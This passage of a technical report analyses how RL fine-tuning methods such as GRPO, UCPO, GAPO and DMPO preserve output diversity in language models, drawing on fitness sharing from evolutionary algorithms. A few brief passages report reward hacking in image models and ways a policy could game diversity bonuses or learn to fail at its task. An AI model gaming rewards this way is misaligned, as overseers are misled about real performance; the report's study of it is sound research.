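Pass@k can also rise without any new strategies, so Hu and colleagues examined strategies directly. For 20 hard AIME problems, they collected human solutions, usually three to five per problem, and merged those that shared a core idea. They drew 32 samples from Qwen2.5-7B before and after training and recorded which human methods appeared among the correct answers. After training, coverage of these methods was the same on 16 problems and higher on the other 4. On one geometry problem, it rose from two of five methods to all five.

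The comparison was with the model before any reinforcement learning, so it can't separate the effect of the weighting from the effect of training in general. It also used only four problems, and if neither model were better, the trained one would still do better on all four with probability 1/16.

### What division does to a penalty

In an example group of eight rollouts, three are correct and five are wrong. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so GRPO gives each correct rollout an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. Two of the correct rollouts share a strategy, and the third uses a different one. Four of the wrong rollouts share an error, and the fifth makes a different one.

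With a = 1, the two similar correct rollouts get +0.65 each and the unusual one keeps its +1.29, as intended. But each copy of the common error gets −0.19, while the unusual failure keeps its −0.77. The update therefore penalises the unusual failure four times as heavily as each copy of the common error.

Under GRPO, the common error's cluster receives a total of −3.10 and the lone error's cluster −0.77, so training penalises the most frequent mistake most heavily. After the division, both clusters receive −0.77, so the weighting that protects rare correct strategies also reduces the penalty on common errors.

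The judge groups rollouts by strategy whether or not they are correct, so a strategy that the model often tries but seldom completes gets little credit when it works. For example, if one correct rollout shares its strategy with four failed ones, its cluster has five members and its advantage shrinks from +1.29 to +0.26.

When every response in a group is correct, all the advantages are zero, and they stay zero after division. Such a group creates no pressure towards diversity, even if seven responses use one strategy and only one uses another.

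The division also means that GRPO's advantages no longer add up to zero within a group. In the example, they add up to +1.03. In the softmax model, a non-zero sum S changes each mode's logit by −p × S, where p is the mode's probability, on top of the change from the mode's own rollouts. A positive S therefore lowers the logits of common modes most, but S is usually negative once most rollouts are correct, and it then raises them most.

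Suppose seven rollouts are correct, split 5 and 2 between two strategies, and one is wrong. The wrong one has an advantage of −2.65, and S is −1.89. If the probabilities match the shares in the group, the logit of the more common strategy rises by 1.56 and that of the rarer one by 0.85. Under GRPO, they would rise by 1.89 and 0.76. The more common strategy's logit still grows relative to the rarer one's, but at about 63% of the rate under GRPO.

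Uniqueness-Aware RL should therefore slow the concentration on one correct strategy, but not create the stable balance that fitness sharing does. This prediction is this report's own, and Hu and colleagues didn't test it. They found that token-level entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next word, fell steadily under GRPO and stayed higher under their method. That is consistent with a slower collapse, though they argue that token-level randomness is a poor guide to the variety of strategies.

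Other designs withhold the bonus from failed attempts. *All Roads Lead to Rome* (2026) describes a method for models that process images and text. The method sorts rollouts into clusters and computes advantages within each. It rewards a rollout for differing from the other clusters only if its answer is accurate.

### Dividing the reward instead

Inverse probability scaling, the method Sinha and colleagues propose, divides each rollout's reward by the frequency of its outcome in the group before GRPO computes advantages. Wrong answers have a reward of zero, so the division leaves them all equal. In the group above, the two similar correct rollouts each get an advantage of +0.71, the unusual one gets +2.12 and every wrong one gets −0.71.

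The pressure towards rare rollouts persists even when every answer is correct. In a group split 7 to 1, the rare rollout gets +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. This is fitness sharing in the strict sense, with the same equilibrium, where the policy samples each mode in proportion to its reward.

On three HypoSpace tasks, the trained models found the following shares of all valid answers.

| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | Inverse probability scaling |
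| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| 3D reconstruction | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

FlowRL trains the policy to match a target distribution. The 43.9% comes from the best of the 15 combinations of group size and minimum probability that Sinha and colleagues tried on that task, so it is somewhat inflated.

They also used the method to design drug-like molecules, where success means finding many different molecules above a quality threshold. With 10,000 evaluations on one task, the method found 7,371 such molecules, compared with 5,695 for REINVENT, an established reinforcement learning method for molecular design. At a stricter threshold, it found 1,580, compared with REINVENT's 418. On a second task with half as many evaluations, it found 1,478, while REINVENT found about one.

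Sharing preserves diversity only in the features used to count similar solutions. In a small grid experiment, 35 paths led to one outcome and 7 to another with the same reward. The policy trained with GRPO reached the first outcome almost every time, while the one trained with inverse probability scaling reached both at similar frequencies. Within each outcome, however, the second policy still collapsed onto a few of the available paths, because the count did not distinguish between paths.

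Some methods multiply the quality score by a measure of diversity instead of dividing it by a count. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) introduces Darling, which uses a learned classifier to decide which outputs are equivalent. According to *Creative Priming* (2026), Darling multiplies a reward model's raw quality score by a diversity signal from this classifier. A related method, DGRPO, multiplies quality by the output's average distance from the rest of its group.

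Multiplying quality by diversity gives no reward to a novel output of zero quality. But a reward model's raw score can be negative, and in that case a rare bad output again scores lower than an equally bad common one. DGRPO avoids this by first passing the score through a logistic function, which keeps it between 0 and 1.

A graded measure of similarity is even closer to the original sharing function. The survey *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a method that estimates how densely a group's outputs cluster by meaning and reduces the reward for redundant ones.

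### Using the model's own probabilities

Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), from Lochab and colleagues, treats a correct rollout as rare if the model assigns it a low probability, so it needs no judge or clusters. UCPO redistributes the total advantage that GRPO would give to the correct rollouts. It divides a fraction 1 − τ equally among them and the remaining fraction τ in inverse proportion to their probabilities.

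If a group has two correct rollouts and one is three times as probable as the other, setting τ = 0.5 multiplies the more probable rollout's GRPO advantage by 0.75 and the other's by 1.25. Wrong rollouts keep their usual advantage, so a lone failure receives no extra penalty.

Lochab and colleagues start from an objective that rewards total accuracy and subtracts τ times the KL divergence between the uniform distribution over correct outputs and the policy's distribution over them. They prove that its only optimum is a policy that is always correct and gives every correct output the same probability. They also show that this policy keeps the most accuracy in the worst case if some correct outputs later stop being acceptable.

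The practical update is weaker than the objective, since it slows the collapse but doesn't by itself lead to the uniform policy. It redistributes an existing total, so it has nothing to distribute when all rollouts are correct. While errors remain, the more common of two correct outputs in the softmax model still gains probability relative to the rarer one for any τ below 1, at 1 − τ times the rate under GRPO (derived here).

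An even spread over outputs also differs from an even spread over modes. If one strategy has 1,000 possible wordings and another has 10, the uniform policy uses the first 100 times as often.

The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks, in per cent. The last column has the best result among five other methods for preserving diversity.

| Model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, UCPO | Pass@64, GRPO | Pass@64, UCPO | Pass@64, best rival |
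| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8 | 39.7 | 74.8 | 78.3 | 77.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 | 47.6 | 79.7 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 | 33.9 | 68.4 | 73.2 | 72.4 |

UCPO clearly beat GRPO at 64 samples, but its lead over the best competing method was less than one point each time, and the smallest model lost two points of single-answer accuracy. The better evidence for diversity is the share of mathematical expressions in each correct solution that appear in no other correct solution to the same problem. This share averaged 21.5% under UCPO, 18.2% under GRPO and at most 18.7% under the other methods.

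### Rewarding an even spread over a list

Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, consider prompts such as "pick one item from this list". With L valid items, a rollout that picks an item with share f among the group's valid answers earns

1 − (f − 1/L),

and an invalid answer earns −1. They call the method Group-Aware Policy Optimization, or GAPO. Suppose the list has eight planets and a group of eight rollouts contains six "Earth" and two "Mars". The rewards are 0.375 and 0.875, and after GRPO's normalisation the advantages are −0.58 and +1.73. Even the most repeated valid item earns at least 1/L, so it always scores above an invalid one.

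GAPO subtracts a share where fitness sharing divides by a count. When all valid items are equally good, both lead to an even split. When rewards differ, they lead to different balances. If training subtracts c times a mode's probability from its reward, two surviving modes settle where their probabilities differ by (r₁ − r₂)/c. For rewards of 1 and 0.5 and c = 1, the split is 75% to 25%, compared with 67% to 33% under sharing. With c = 0.5 the weaker mode disappears, whereas exact sharing always leaves it a portion. (This comparison is derived here. Anschel and colleagues used equally valid items only.)

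Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters were fine-tuned on random lists of 4 to 12 items and tested on categories left out of the training lists. The trained models chose almost uniformly from lists of eight items. Their answers also became more varied when the question didn't include a list. Across ten categories, including cities and celebrities, the 32-billion-parameter model gave an average of 147 different answers when asked 500 times to name an example, up from 24 before training.

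Diversity can evidently spread from one kind of prompt to another through shared weights, as collapse does. In eight short creative writing tasks, the average distance in meaning between two outputs also rose from 0.20 to 0.41.

Accuracy changed little overall, on samples of about 200 questions per benchmark. On the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the score fell from 83.5% to 77.2% under strict answer matching but rose from 86.5% to 90.5% under a more lenient rule. GAPO needs a list of valid answers during training, which limits where it can be used directly.

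### Counting final answers

Mathematics problems have no such list, but their final answers are easy to compare. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) found that models gave fewer than 50 different final answers per question on average, even over many samples. The paper tests two ways of counting these answers.

The historical count, N, is the number of times the model has given an answer to a question since training began. The bonus is 1/√N, so it starts at 1 and falls to 0.5 at the fourth occurrence and 0.1 at the hundredth. This follows the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, a standard way to make a learner try neglected options. The within-group count uses only the current rollouts. It subtracts the fraction of the group made up of other rollouts with the same answer, so an answer that appears five times in a group of eight gets −0.5.

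Both terms are added to the advantage after normalisation, with a weight of 0.1 or 0.2. With right-or-wrong rewards, the normalised advantages of correct and wrong rollouts differ by at least 2, so the bonus can't give a wrong answer a higher advantage than a correct one. If no rollout is correct, all GRPO advantages are zero and the bonus is the only training signal.

A mathematics problem usually has a single correct final answer, so these counts can't distinguish two correct solutions. Using them should therefore diversify only wrong answers, and the measurements are consistent with this. On questions the model had not yet solved, the within-group penalty raised the number of different answers in a group of eight from 4.81 to 5.39. On solved questions, the number rose only from 2.279 to 2.284.

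When a model has not yet found the right answer to a question, it helps for its wrong answers to vary. Song and colleagues compared the answers a model gave over the course of GRPO training with an equal number drawn from the untrained model. The model in training gave fewer different answers even on unsolved questions, where GRPO gives no direct signal, an effect they call the transfer of diversity degradation. It also eventually solved fewer questions in total than the untrained model.

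The plain historical bonus improved results on the training questions but not consistently on test questions. It worked better after Song and colleagues subtracted a constant from it. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a positive bonus until its fourth appearance and a negative one afterwards. They also switched the bonus off in groups where every answer was correct, because it would otherwise penalise correct answers that had appeared often.

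The historical count does not maintain a lasting balance between answers, because as N grows, the bonus for every familiar answer approaches the same value and stops distinguishing between them. Song and colleagues point out that a policy could even earn the bonus by filling each group with copies of whichever answer has the lowest count so far. Conversely, a model could avoid the within-group penalty by repeating the same eight different answers in every epoch, without ever finding a new one.

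They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on two datasets each, with three random seeds. At the end of training, pass@32 was 1.4 to 4.8 percentage points higher with the within-group penalty than with GRPO in all four cases. At each method's best checkpoint the difference was at most half a point, so the penalty mainly prevented a late decline. The historical bonus with a constant improved single-answer accuracy the most, raising the best pass@1 by 1.0 to 2.5 points.

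### One group under six rules

The table applies each rule to the group of three correct and five wrong rollouts, using numbers calculated for this report. For UCPO, τ is assumed to be 0.5, and the rare correct rollout is assumed to be half as probable as each of the other two correct ones. For GAPO, the two correct strategies are used as the list of valid items. The last row uses a weight of 0.2, and all three correct rollouts are assumed to share a final answer.

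| Rule | Each common correct rollout | Rare correct rollout | Each common error | Lone error | All correct, split 7 to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 | No signal |
| Uniqueness-Aware RL, a = 1 | +0.65 | +1.29 | −0.19 | −0.77 | No signal |
| Inverse probability scaling | +0.71 | +2.12 | −0.71 | −0.71 | Favours the rare one |
| UCPO | +1.13 | +1.61 | −0.77 | −0.77 | No signal |
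| GAPO | +1.17 | +1.52 | −0.77 | −0.77 | Favours the rare one |
| Within-group answer penalty | +1.24 | +1.24 | −0.85 | −0.77 | No preference |

The last column shows which methods can restore a lost balance and which can only slow its loss. A missing signal does no new harm, but it leaves Uniqueness-Aware RL and UCPO unable to undo any narrowing that happened while the model was still making mistakes.

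The two error columns show that Uniqueness-Aware RL penalises a lone error much more heavily than each copy of a common one, while the within-group penalty punishes a lone error slightly less heavily.

### Matching a target distribution

A developer can specify the desired distribution of outputs and train the policy to match it, instead of adjusting rewards until the right balance emerges. *FlowRL*, by Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, does this with a technique from GFlowNets, which are models designed to sample outcomes in proportion to reward. The target probability of an output grows exponentially with its reward, and a learned quantity makes the probabilities sum to one. Zhu and colleagues report an average gain of 10% over GRPO on mathematics benchmarks.

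In the experiments by Sinha and colleagues, however, FlowRL did no better than GRPO at covering many answers. It scored lower than GRPO on two of the three HypoSpace tasks, and both methods collapsed onto a single region of a grid that had four equally good ones.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, blame the direction of the KL divergence that FlowRL uses to measure the distance to its target. KL divergence isn't symmetric. FlowRL minimises the "reverse" version, which averages over the policy's own samples, so a target mode that the policy never produces has little influence on the update. The "forward" version averages over the target and heavily penalises any mode the policy leaves out, but computing it requires samples from the target, which are unavailable. Both versions are zero only when the policy equals the target, so they lead to different results only because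 sampling and models are limited.

Their method, DMPO, approximates the forward version within each group. It gives every rollout a target share proportional to exp(reward/α), where α controls how strongly the target favours high rewards. It then compares these shares with the model's relative likelihoods for the same rollouts and adds the squared difference to the GRPO loss. Because this term doesn't pass through the advantage, it stays active when every rollout is correct.

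On difficult optimisation problems, such as finding short routes, DMPO raised solution quality, measured against a near-optimal solver, from 40.1% to 43.9% on problems given as text and from 38.4% to 43.1% on problems given as images. Accuracy on mathematics rose by 2.0%. These scores measure answer quality, so they are only indirect evidence of diversity.

DMPO's theory also has a gap. *Beyond Mode Collapse* states that a perfect match makes the policy sample outputs in proportion to exp(reward/α). But DMPO compares average log-probabilities per token, to avoid penalising long answers. If two equally good 500-token answers have averages of −0.4 and −0.5, DMPO treats the first as about 1.1 times as likely as the second, although the model is e⁵⁰ times as likely to produce it. A nearly perfect match can therefore leave the actual probabilities far from the target (derived here).

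The choice of target can matter more than the choice of divergence. GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the optimum of the usual objective with a KL penalty is itself a collapsed policy. They show that weak penalties and equal rewards, both common in practice, tend to produce a target with a single mode.

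This follows from the formula for the optimum, reference probability times exp(reward/β). With β = 0.01, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies an output's relative probability by about 22,000. When two modes earn the same reward, the optimum keeps the reference model's ratio between them, even if it is 100 to 1.

GX-Chen and colleagues rescale the rewards so that the target distribution gives substantial probability to every high-reward region. By the same formula, the rarer mode needs an extra reward of β × ln 100 to become as likely as the other, which is only 0.046 for β = 0.01. In their experiments on language models and on models that design molecules, rescaling improved both quality and diversity with either direction of the KL divergence, while each direction failed without it.

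## When sharing becomes unstable

Fitness sharing reaches a stable balance between niches only if selection responds to the size of fitness differences. When a niche holds slightly too few candidates, their shared fitness is slightly too high, so they should be copied slightly more often than the rest, as happens under fitness-proportional selection. Other selection schemes use only the order of the scores, so a tiny lead has the same effect as a large one and the correction overshoots. GRPO can cause a similar problem when the reward includes a rarity bonus, because dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences in reward.

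### Sharing with tournament selection

Tournament selection draws a few candidates at random and copies the best of them. Suppose 100 candidates are split 52 and 48 between two peaks of height 1, and each tournament has two contestants. The shared fitnesses are 1/52 = 0.0192 and 1/48 = 0.0208, so a candidate from the less crowded peak beats any candidate from the other. The crowded peak gets a copy only when both contestants come from it, which happens 27% of the time (0.52²). The next generation therefore splits about 27 to 73, whereas fitness-proportional selection would produce a 50 to 50 split on average.

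Now the second peak is the crowded one, and the error reverses. Ignoring sampling noise, the number of candidates on the first peak runs 52, 27, 47, 72, 51, 26, 46 and so on, without ever settling (calculated here). In each generation the crowded peak's share x becomes x², which multiplies any small difference in x by about 2x, a factor greater than 1 whenever x is above one half. The difference between two populations with almost the same split therefore grows, which is characteristic of chaos.

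These swings can empty a small niche. In the earlier example, 12 candidates on peaks of heights 1 and 0.5 balance at 8 and 4. If the low peak happens to hold 5, its candidates lose every tournament against those on the high peak, and there is a 10% chance that the next generation has no candidates there, compared with 0.8% under fitness-proportional selection.

Oei, Goldberg and Chang described the problem in a 1991 technical report. Horn, Nafpliotis and Goldberg (1994), in *A Niched Pareto Genetic Algorithm for Multiobjective Optimization*, summarise the finding that the "naive" combination of sharing and tournament selection makes niche sizes fluctuate wildly and the algorithm behave chaotically.

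### Counting niches while the next generation fills

To remedy this, Oei, Goldberg and Chang proposed continuously updated sharing, which calculates niche counts from the partly filled next generation instead of the current one. MMGAs' *Fitness sharing* (2011), a guide from the University of Valladolid, sets out the steps. The first tournament uses raw fitness because no parents have been selected yet. Each selected parent then lowers the shared fitness of nearby candidates, and the next tournament uses the lowered values.

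An error now lasts for a few selections instead of a whole generation. With two equal peaks and an evenly split current population, the peak with fewer candidates in the new generation gets the next place with probability 3/4. The two peaks finish about one candidate apart on average, regardless of population size (calculated here).

The method also has a niche size limit, n*. If both contestants come from niches smaller than n*, the fitter one wins. Otherwise, the one from the smaller niche wins, because that niche is at greater risk of disappearing.

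Horn and colleagues built continuous updating into an algorithm for problems with two conflicting goals. In one test, the goals were to maximise the number of ones in a 12-bit string and the number of neighbouring pairs of unlike bits. Seven combinations of these two scores are optimal, meaning that no other string does better on one goal without doing worse on the other. After 100 generations, 100 candidates occupied six of the seven, with between 11 and 26 on each, and Horn and colleagues saw the subpopulations stay roughly equal over many generations. This test is easier than one with peaks of unequal height, because the algorithm used niche counts only to break ties between contestants of about the same quality.

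Sareni and Krähenbühl got a less favourable result when they compared three selection schemes on two landscapes, one with equal peaks and one with peaks from 1 down to 0.25. Stochastic universal selection did best. Tournament selection formed no stable subpopulations, even with continuously updated sharing, and its distribution over the peaks fluctuated strongly from one generation to the next.

The third scheme, stochastic remainder selection, gives each candidate its expected number of copies, rounded down, and fills the remaining places by chance. With only 30 candidates and 30 generations, both this scheme and tournament selection lost peaks. The results are averages over ten runs without mutation, so lost peaks were hard to recover. Continuous updating removes the delay in the count, but tournament selection still doesn't account for how much better the winner is.

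### What standardisation does to shared rewards

GRPO has no tournaments, but it rescales each group's rewards to the same spread. Suppose all eight rollouts for a prompt are correct and fall into two modes, and sharing divides each rollout's reward of 1 by the number of rollouts in its mode. For each split, the table shows the total advantage of the smaller mode's rollouts and how often the split occurs when the policy is equally likely to produce either mode (all calculated for this report).

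| Split | With division by the standard deviation | Without it | How often at 50–50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7–1 | 2.65 | 0.75 | 6% |
| 6–2 | 3.46 | 0.50 | 22% |
| 5–3 | 3.87 | 0.25 | 44% |
| 4–4 | 0 | 0 | 27% |

Without division by the standard deviation, the push towards the smaller mode shrinks as the group approaches balance. With it, the push grows and then drops to zero at an exact tie. The rewards in such a group take only two values, and the division cancels the distance between them, so GRPO behaves like a tournament in this respect. If the smaller mode has m rollouts, its total advantage is √(m(8 − m)), whatever the two rewards are.

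Some implementations use the unbiased standard deviation, as *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) describes. This changes the figures for 7–1 and 5–3 to 2.47 and 3.62, but the pattern is the same.

The weight of a diversity bonus also cancels when every rollout in a group has the same accuracy. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) combines an accuracy reward with a diversity reward and notes that the diversity reward alone then supplies the variance GRPO needs. The paper presents this as a benefit, because the model would otherwise learn nothing from the group. But a diversity weight of 0.01 produces practically the same advantages in such a group as a weight of 0.5, so a developer can't limit the bonus's effect there by giving it a small weight.

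Wrong answers reduce this amplification. In a group of seven correct rollouts split 4 and 3 between two modes, each rollout in the smaller mode gets an advantage about 2.0 higher than each rollout in the larger one. Adding one wrong rollout cuts the gap to 0.8, because the wrong answer accounts for most of the spread in rewards. The amplification is therefore strongest on prompts that the model has already mastered. Hu and colleagues avoid it in Uniqueness-Aware RL by applying the rarity weight after GRPO has standardised the advantages.

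### Noise or oscillation

When a policy is split exactly 50–50 between two modes, 73% of groups are uneven by chance, and all of these except the rare 8–0 groups trigger a push. Half of the pushes favour each mode, so they cancel on average. Tournament selection acts on the exact count of the whole population, but GRPO acts on small random samples, which blurs the cut-off. The average push therefore falls smoothly to zero as the policy approaches balance.

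In the softmax model, dividing by the standard deviation makes the average push back towards 50–50 about eight times as strong near the balance, and the random part of each update about nine times as strong. The division therefore acts mostly like a higher learning rate that applies only to diversity. If one 5–3 group moves a standardised policy from 50% to 52.5%, the policy's split typically wanders about 4.6 percentage points either side of even. With the same learning rate and no division, it wanders about 1.4 points.

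Regular swings from one side to the other would take much larger steps. They appear in the model only when a single 5–3 group could move the policy from 50–50 to about 89–11. The predicted result of standardised sharing at ordinary step sizes is therefore a noisy balance and not the wild fluctuation of niche sizes under tournaments. (All of these figures are derived here and describe one prompt with two modes and independent logits.)

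Game theorists have studied the same dependence on step size. In a congestion game, a choice becomes less rewarding as more players make it, as happens on a busy road or in a crowded niche. In *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017) analyse players who adjust by a constant step, whose behaviour can converge, cycle or become chaotic.

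Out-of-date counts lower the largest stable step size. Versions of fitness sharing differ in where they take their counts from, and the most common choice, according to *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018), is parents and offspring together. In fine-tuning, the counts go out of date when training reuses a batch of rollouts for several updates. The advantages keep pushing the model towards a mode that was rare when the batch was sampled, even if it is no longer rare. Eight updates on one batch act roughly like a single update eight times as large, so the largest stable step is about one eighth of what it would be with one update per batch.

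Clipping limits the damage, because GRPO usually stops reinforcing a sample once its probability has risen by a set fraction, often 20%, above its value when the batch was drawn. If a batch is drawn at 50–50 between two one-token answers, it can then move the policy only to about 60–40. Clipping protects longer answers less, because standard GRPO clips each token separately and the changes in the tokens' probabilities multiply.

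### What training runs show

The most direct measurements come from Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. Their main test adds a bonus to the reward instead of dividing the reward, so each rollout earns the quality of its answer plus λ times the fraction of the other rollouts that gave a different answer. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to choose one of four options, worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, by replying with a single letter. Each letter's probability can be read directly from the model, so measuring it involves no sampling error.

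Gao and colleagues predicted the final policy for 12 combinations of training method, group size and λ. After 500 steps, every run had reached its predicted balance, with a total error across the four options of at most 0.018. For example, with λ = 1 and groups of eight, GRPO without standardisation was predicted to choose the best option 79.2% of the time and chose it 79.7% of the time.

Runs that included the standard deviation also settled, but at a different balance. The table gives the predicted share of the best option for λ = 1, then the measured share with standardisation.

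| Group size | Predicted, not standardised | Predicted, standardised | Measured, standardised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 87.5% | 68.6% | 69.5% |
| 8 | 79.2% | 71.3% | 71.7% |

The shift has the cause described above. Suppose three rollouts in a group of four choose the best option and one chooses the second-best. The lone rollout earns 1.50 against 1.33 for each of the others, a lead of 0.17. In a 2–2 group, the best option leads by 0.50. Without standardisation, the 2–2 group's push towards the best option is four times as strong as the 3–1 group's push away from it. Standardising makes the two pushes almost equal (2 and 1.73), so the second-best option ends up with a larger share. Solving for the balance using the standardised values for 2–2, 3–1 and 1–3 groups gives the 68.6% that Gao and colleagues computed numerically.

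These runs are consistent with the predicted stable balance, but they don't strictly test for oscillation. The published policies are averages over prompts at the end of training. A swing shared by all prompts would probably have shown up in some of the runs, but separate swings on individual prompts could have cancelled out. The options also differed in quality, so the runs did not mainly test near-ties between equally good modes, which standardisation amplifies most.

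A second experiment tracked error during training on GlobalOpinionQA, which pairs survey questions with the answers people gave in different countries. The model has to reproduce the spread of opinion in a given country. The reward is twice the target share of the chosen answer, minus the fraction of the other rollouts that chose the same answer. With groups of four or eight, the error of GRPO without standardisation changed by less than 0.03 between checkpoints 50 steps apart. With standardisation, the same was true for groups of four. Separate runs of the same method differed by up to 0.042. The errors showed no sign of growing swings, although faster swings between checkpoints could have gone unnoticed.

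Gao and colleagues also simulated clipping and reused batches on the four-option problem. They proved that clipping does not move the balance point. With exact updates, every run reached the same balance as ordinary training, even though clipping affected 54% to 100% of samples early on. With sampled batches of 256 rollouts, the summed error was at most 0.008 with one pass over each batch, 0.025 with four and 0.074 with eight. Reusing batches made the policies slightly too concentrated. These errors were measured on the policy averaged over the last 1,000 iterations. They show that old counts move the average only a little, but averaging would hide swings around the balance.

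### The cost of leaving out the standard deviation

Omitting the division is the simplest way to make a rarity bonus proportional again, and several experiments support it. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* tested this with a reward model, whose scores are noisy and often close together, and found that both the quality and the diversity of the outputs improved. It made little difference with right-or-wrong rewards. *GARDO* (2025) describes the same problem in image models, where similar images get nearly identical scores and standardisation magnifies meaningless differences. Removing the division reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without producing better images.

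For plain correctness rewards, though, normalising by the standard deviation can help. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using three seeds. On harder school mathematics problems, the model scored 87.1% with each prompt normalised separately and 84.2% without normalisation. On a set of competition problems, it scored 58.3% with normalisation and 54.1% without.

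Training with several rewards can fail more visibly. *GDPO* (2026) trained a model of the same size to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct formatting. After ordinary GRPO, 76% of outputs had the correct format. Without division by the standard deviation, the average over five runs was 0%, although accuracy fell only from 30.2% to 29.3%. A diversity bonus is also a second reward, so dropping the division without checking each reward separately is risky.

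A lower limit on the divisor is a possible compromise. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), which trains models to operate phone apps, traces occasional spikes in the gradient to groups whose standard deviation is close to zero. Its method keeps the divisor above a minimum, and the spikes become rarer. In the example of eight correct rollouts, a minimum of 0.2 would leave the push at 2.65 for a 7–1 split but reduce it to 2.50 for 6–2 and 1.25 for 5–3 (calculated here). The push would again weaken as the split approached balance, and groups with a wide spread would keep their usual divisor.

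### Groups too small to see a bonus

Subtracting the group mean causes a separate problem, which remains even when GRPO no longer divides by the standard deviation. An unusual rollout receives a diversity bonus and also raises the other rollouts' bonuses, since each of them now differs from one more rollout. Their higher bonuses raise the group mean, which GRPO subtracts from the unusual rollout's reward. Gao and colleagues calculate that in a group of K rollouts, a bonus based on comparing pairs keeps only (K − 2)/(2(K − 1)) of the weight it has in the true gradient of the group's average reward. This fraction is 3/7 for groups of eight, 1/3 for groups of four and zero for groups of two.

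In a group of two, both rollouts get the same bonus, so it cancels out of the advantages. Dividing rewards by niche counts fails in the same way (derived here). Two different correct answers earn 1 each and two identical ones earn ½ each, so the advantages are zero in both cases. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* has a matching result for the opposite kind of reward, which is given for agreeing with the rest of the group. The average advantage there contains the factor (K − 2)/K, which is also zero for pairs.

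A larger bonus can even make a small group collapse faster. When training multiplies quality by 1 + λ × distance, the advantage of the first of two rollouts is

½ (q₁ − q₂)(1 + λd),

where q₁ and q₂ are the qualities and d is the distance between the outputs. The distance only magnifies the preference for the better output. Gao and colleagues confirmed this on open-ended prompts. As λ rose from 0.25 to 1 and then 2, the average distance between paired outputs late in training fell from 0.193 to 0.186 and 0.147. With λ = 2 the model gave 2.65 distinct answers in ten samples, down from 4.33 before training.

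The correction, Team-GRPO, gives each rollout credit for how much it changes the group's mean reward. With the same reward and groups of two, it raised the number of distinct answers to 4.56. With groups of eight, GRPO reached 3.51 and Team-GRPO 4.55. For symmetric bonuses, such as a penalty for repeating another rollout's answer, a developer can get the same expected update from GRPO as from Team-GRPO by multiplying the bonus by 3 in groups of four or by 7/3 in groups of eight, but no multiplier works for groups of two.

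### A negative weight on the task

Diversity pressure can also harm task performance. In *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem while developing RePPO, a method that trains several policies together and pushes them towards different behaviours. Their starting objective adds up the quality of all the policies and subtracts a penalty for every pair that behaves alike, with a larger penalty when both policies are good.

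A policy can reduce this penalty by changing its behaviour or by getting worse at the task. The exact gradient includes both options. It multiplies the task reward of policy k by

1 − ½ Σ √(fᵢ/fₖ) × (overlap with policy i),

where f is a policy's quality, the sum runs over the other policies, and the overlap is 1 for identical behaviour and close to 0 for very different behaviour. With two equally good neighbours that behave identically, the weight is already zero. With three it is −0.5, and in a population of 32 identical policies it is −14.5. Training then rewards each policy for failing.

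Two features of the formula, both derived here from the published equations, make this worse. When a policy's quality falls, the ratio fᵢ/fₖ grows, so its task weight becomes more negative. The part of the gradient that separates behaviours is also zero for identical policies, because there is no direction in which to separate them. The pressure to perform badly is therefore strongest on policies that start out alike, which also get the least help moving apart. Dividing fitness by a niche count doesn't create this pressure because, with the counts held fixed, higher raw fitness always gives higher shared fitness.

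Hedayatian and colleagues tested the exact weight on a simulated humanoid that learns to move forward. Training collapsed in all three runs. The best policy scored 282 on average, compared with 8,336 when they fixed the weight at 1. The policies learned low-scoring behaviour such as falling over immediately, and ordinary training didn't recover from it.

The main repair was fixing the task weight at 1. The method also uses moving averages of each policy's score and behaviour, so that one unusual batch doesn't suddenly change the direction of the repulsion. It holds the diversity weights constant while training reuses a batch, then recalculates them from new data. It also caps the total strength of the repulsion. The published ablations cover the task weight and the cap but not the moving averages, so how much the averages contribute is unknown.

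The cap was safe over a wide range. Hedayatian and colleagues measured diversity as the effective number of distinct behaviours among the 32 policies. Raising the cap from 0.1 to 1 increased this number from 3.9 to 6.3, while the mean score stayed near 6,000. Caps above 2 added almost no diversity. At 8, the number of behaviours was 6.7, the same as at 2, but the mean score had fallen from 5,788 to 4,691.

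## Deciding which outputs count as the same

All the methods described so far depend on a rule for deciding when two candidates are similar. In fitness sharing, that rule is the niche radius, and if the radius is wrong, a stable selection scheme only preserves the wrong niches. Fine-tuning adds a second difficulty because a developer also has to choose how to measure the distance between two texts.

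### The niche radius problem

Deb and Goldberg published the usual formula for the radius in 1989. For a search space with n dimensions and q peaks, it is

σ = r / q^(1/n),

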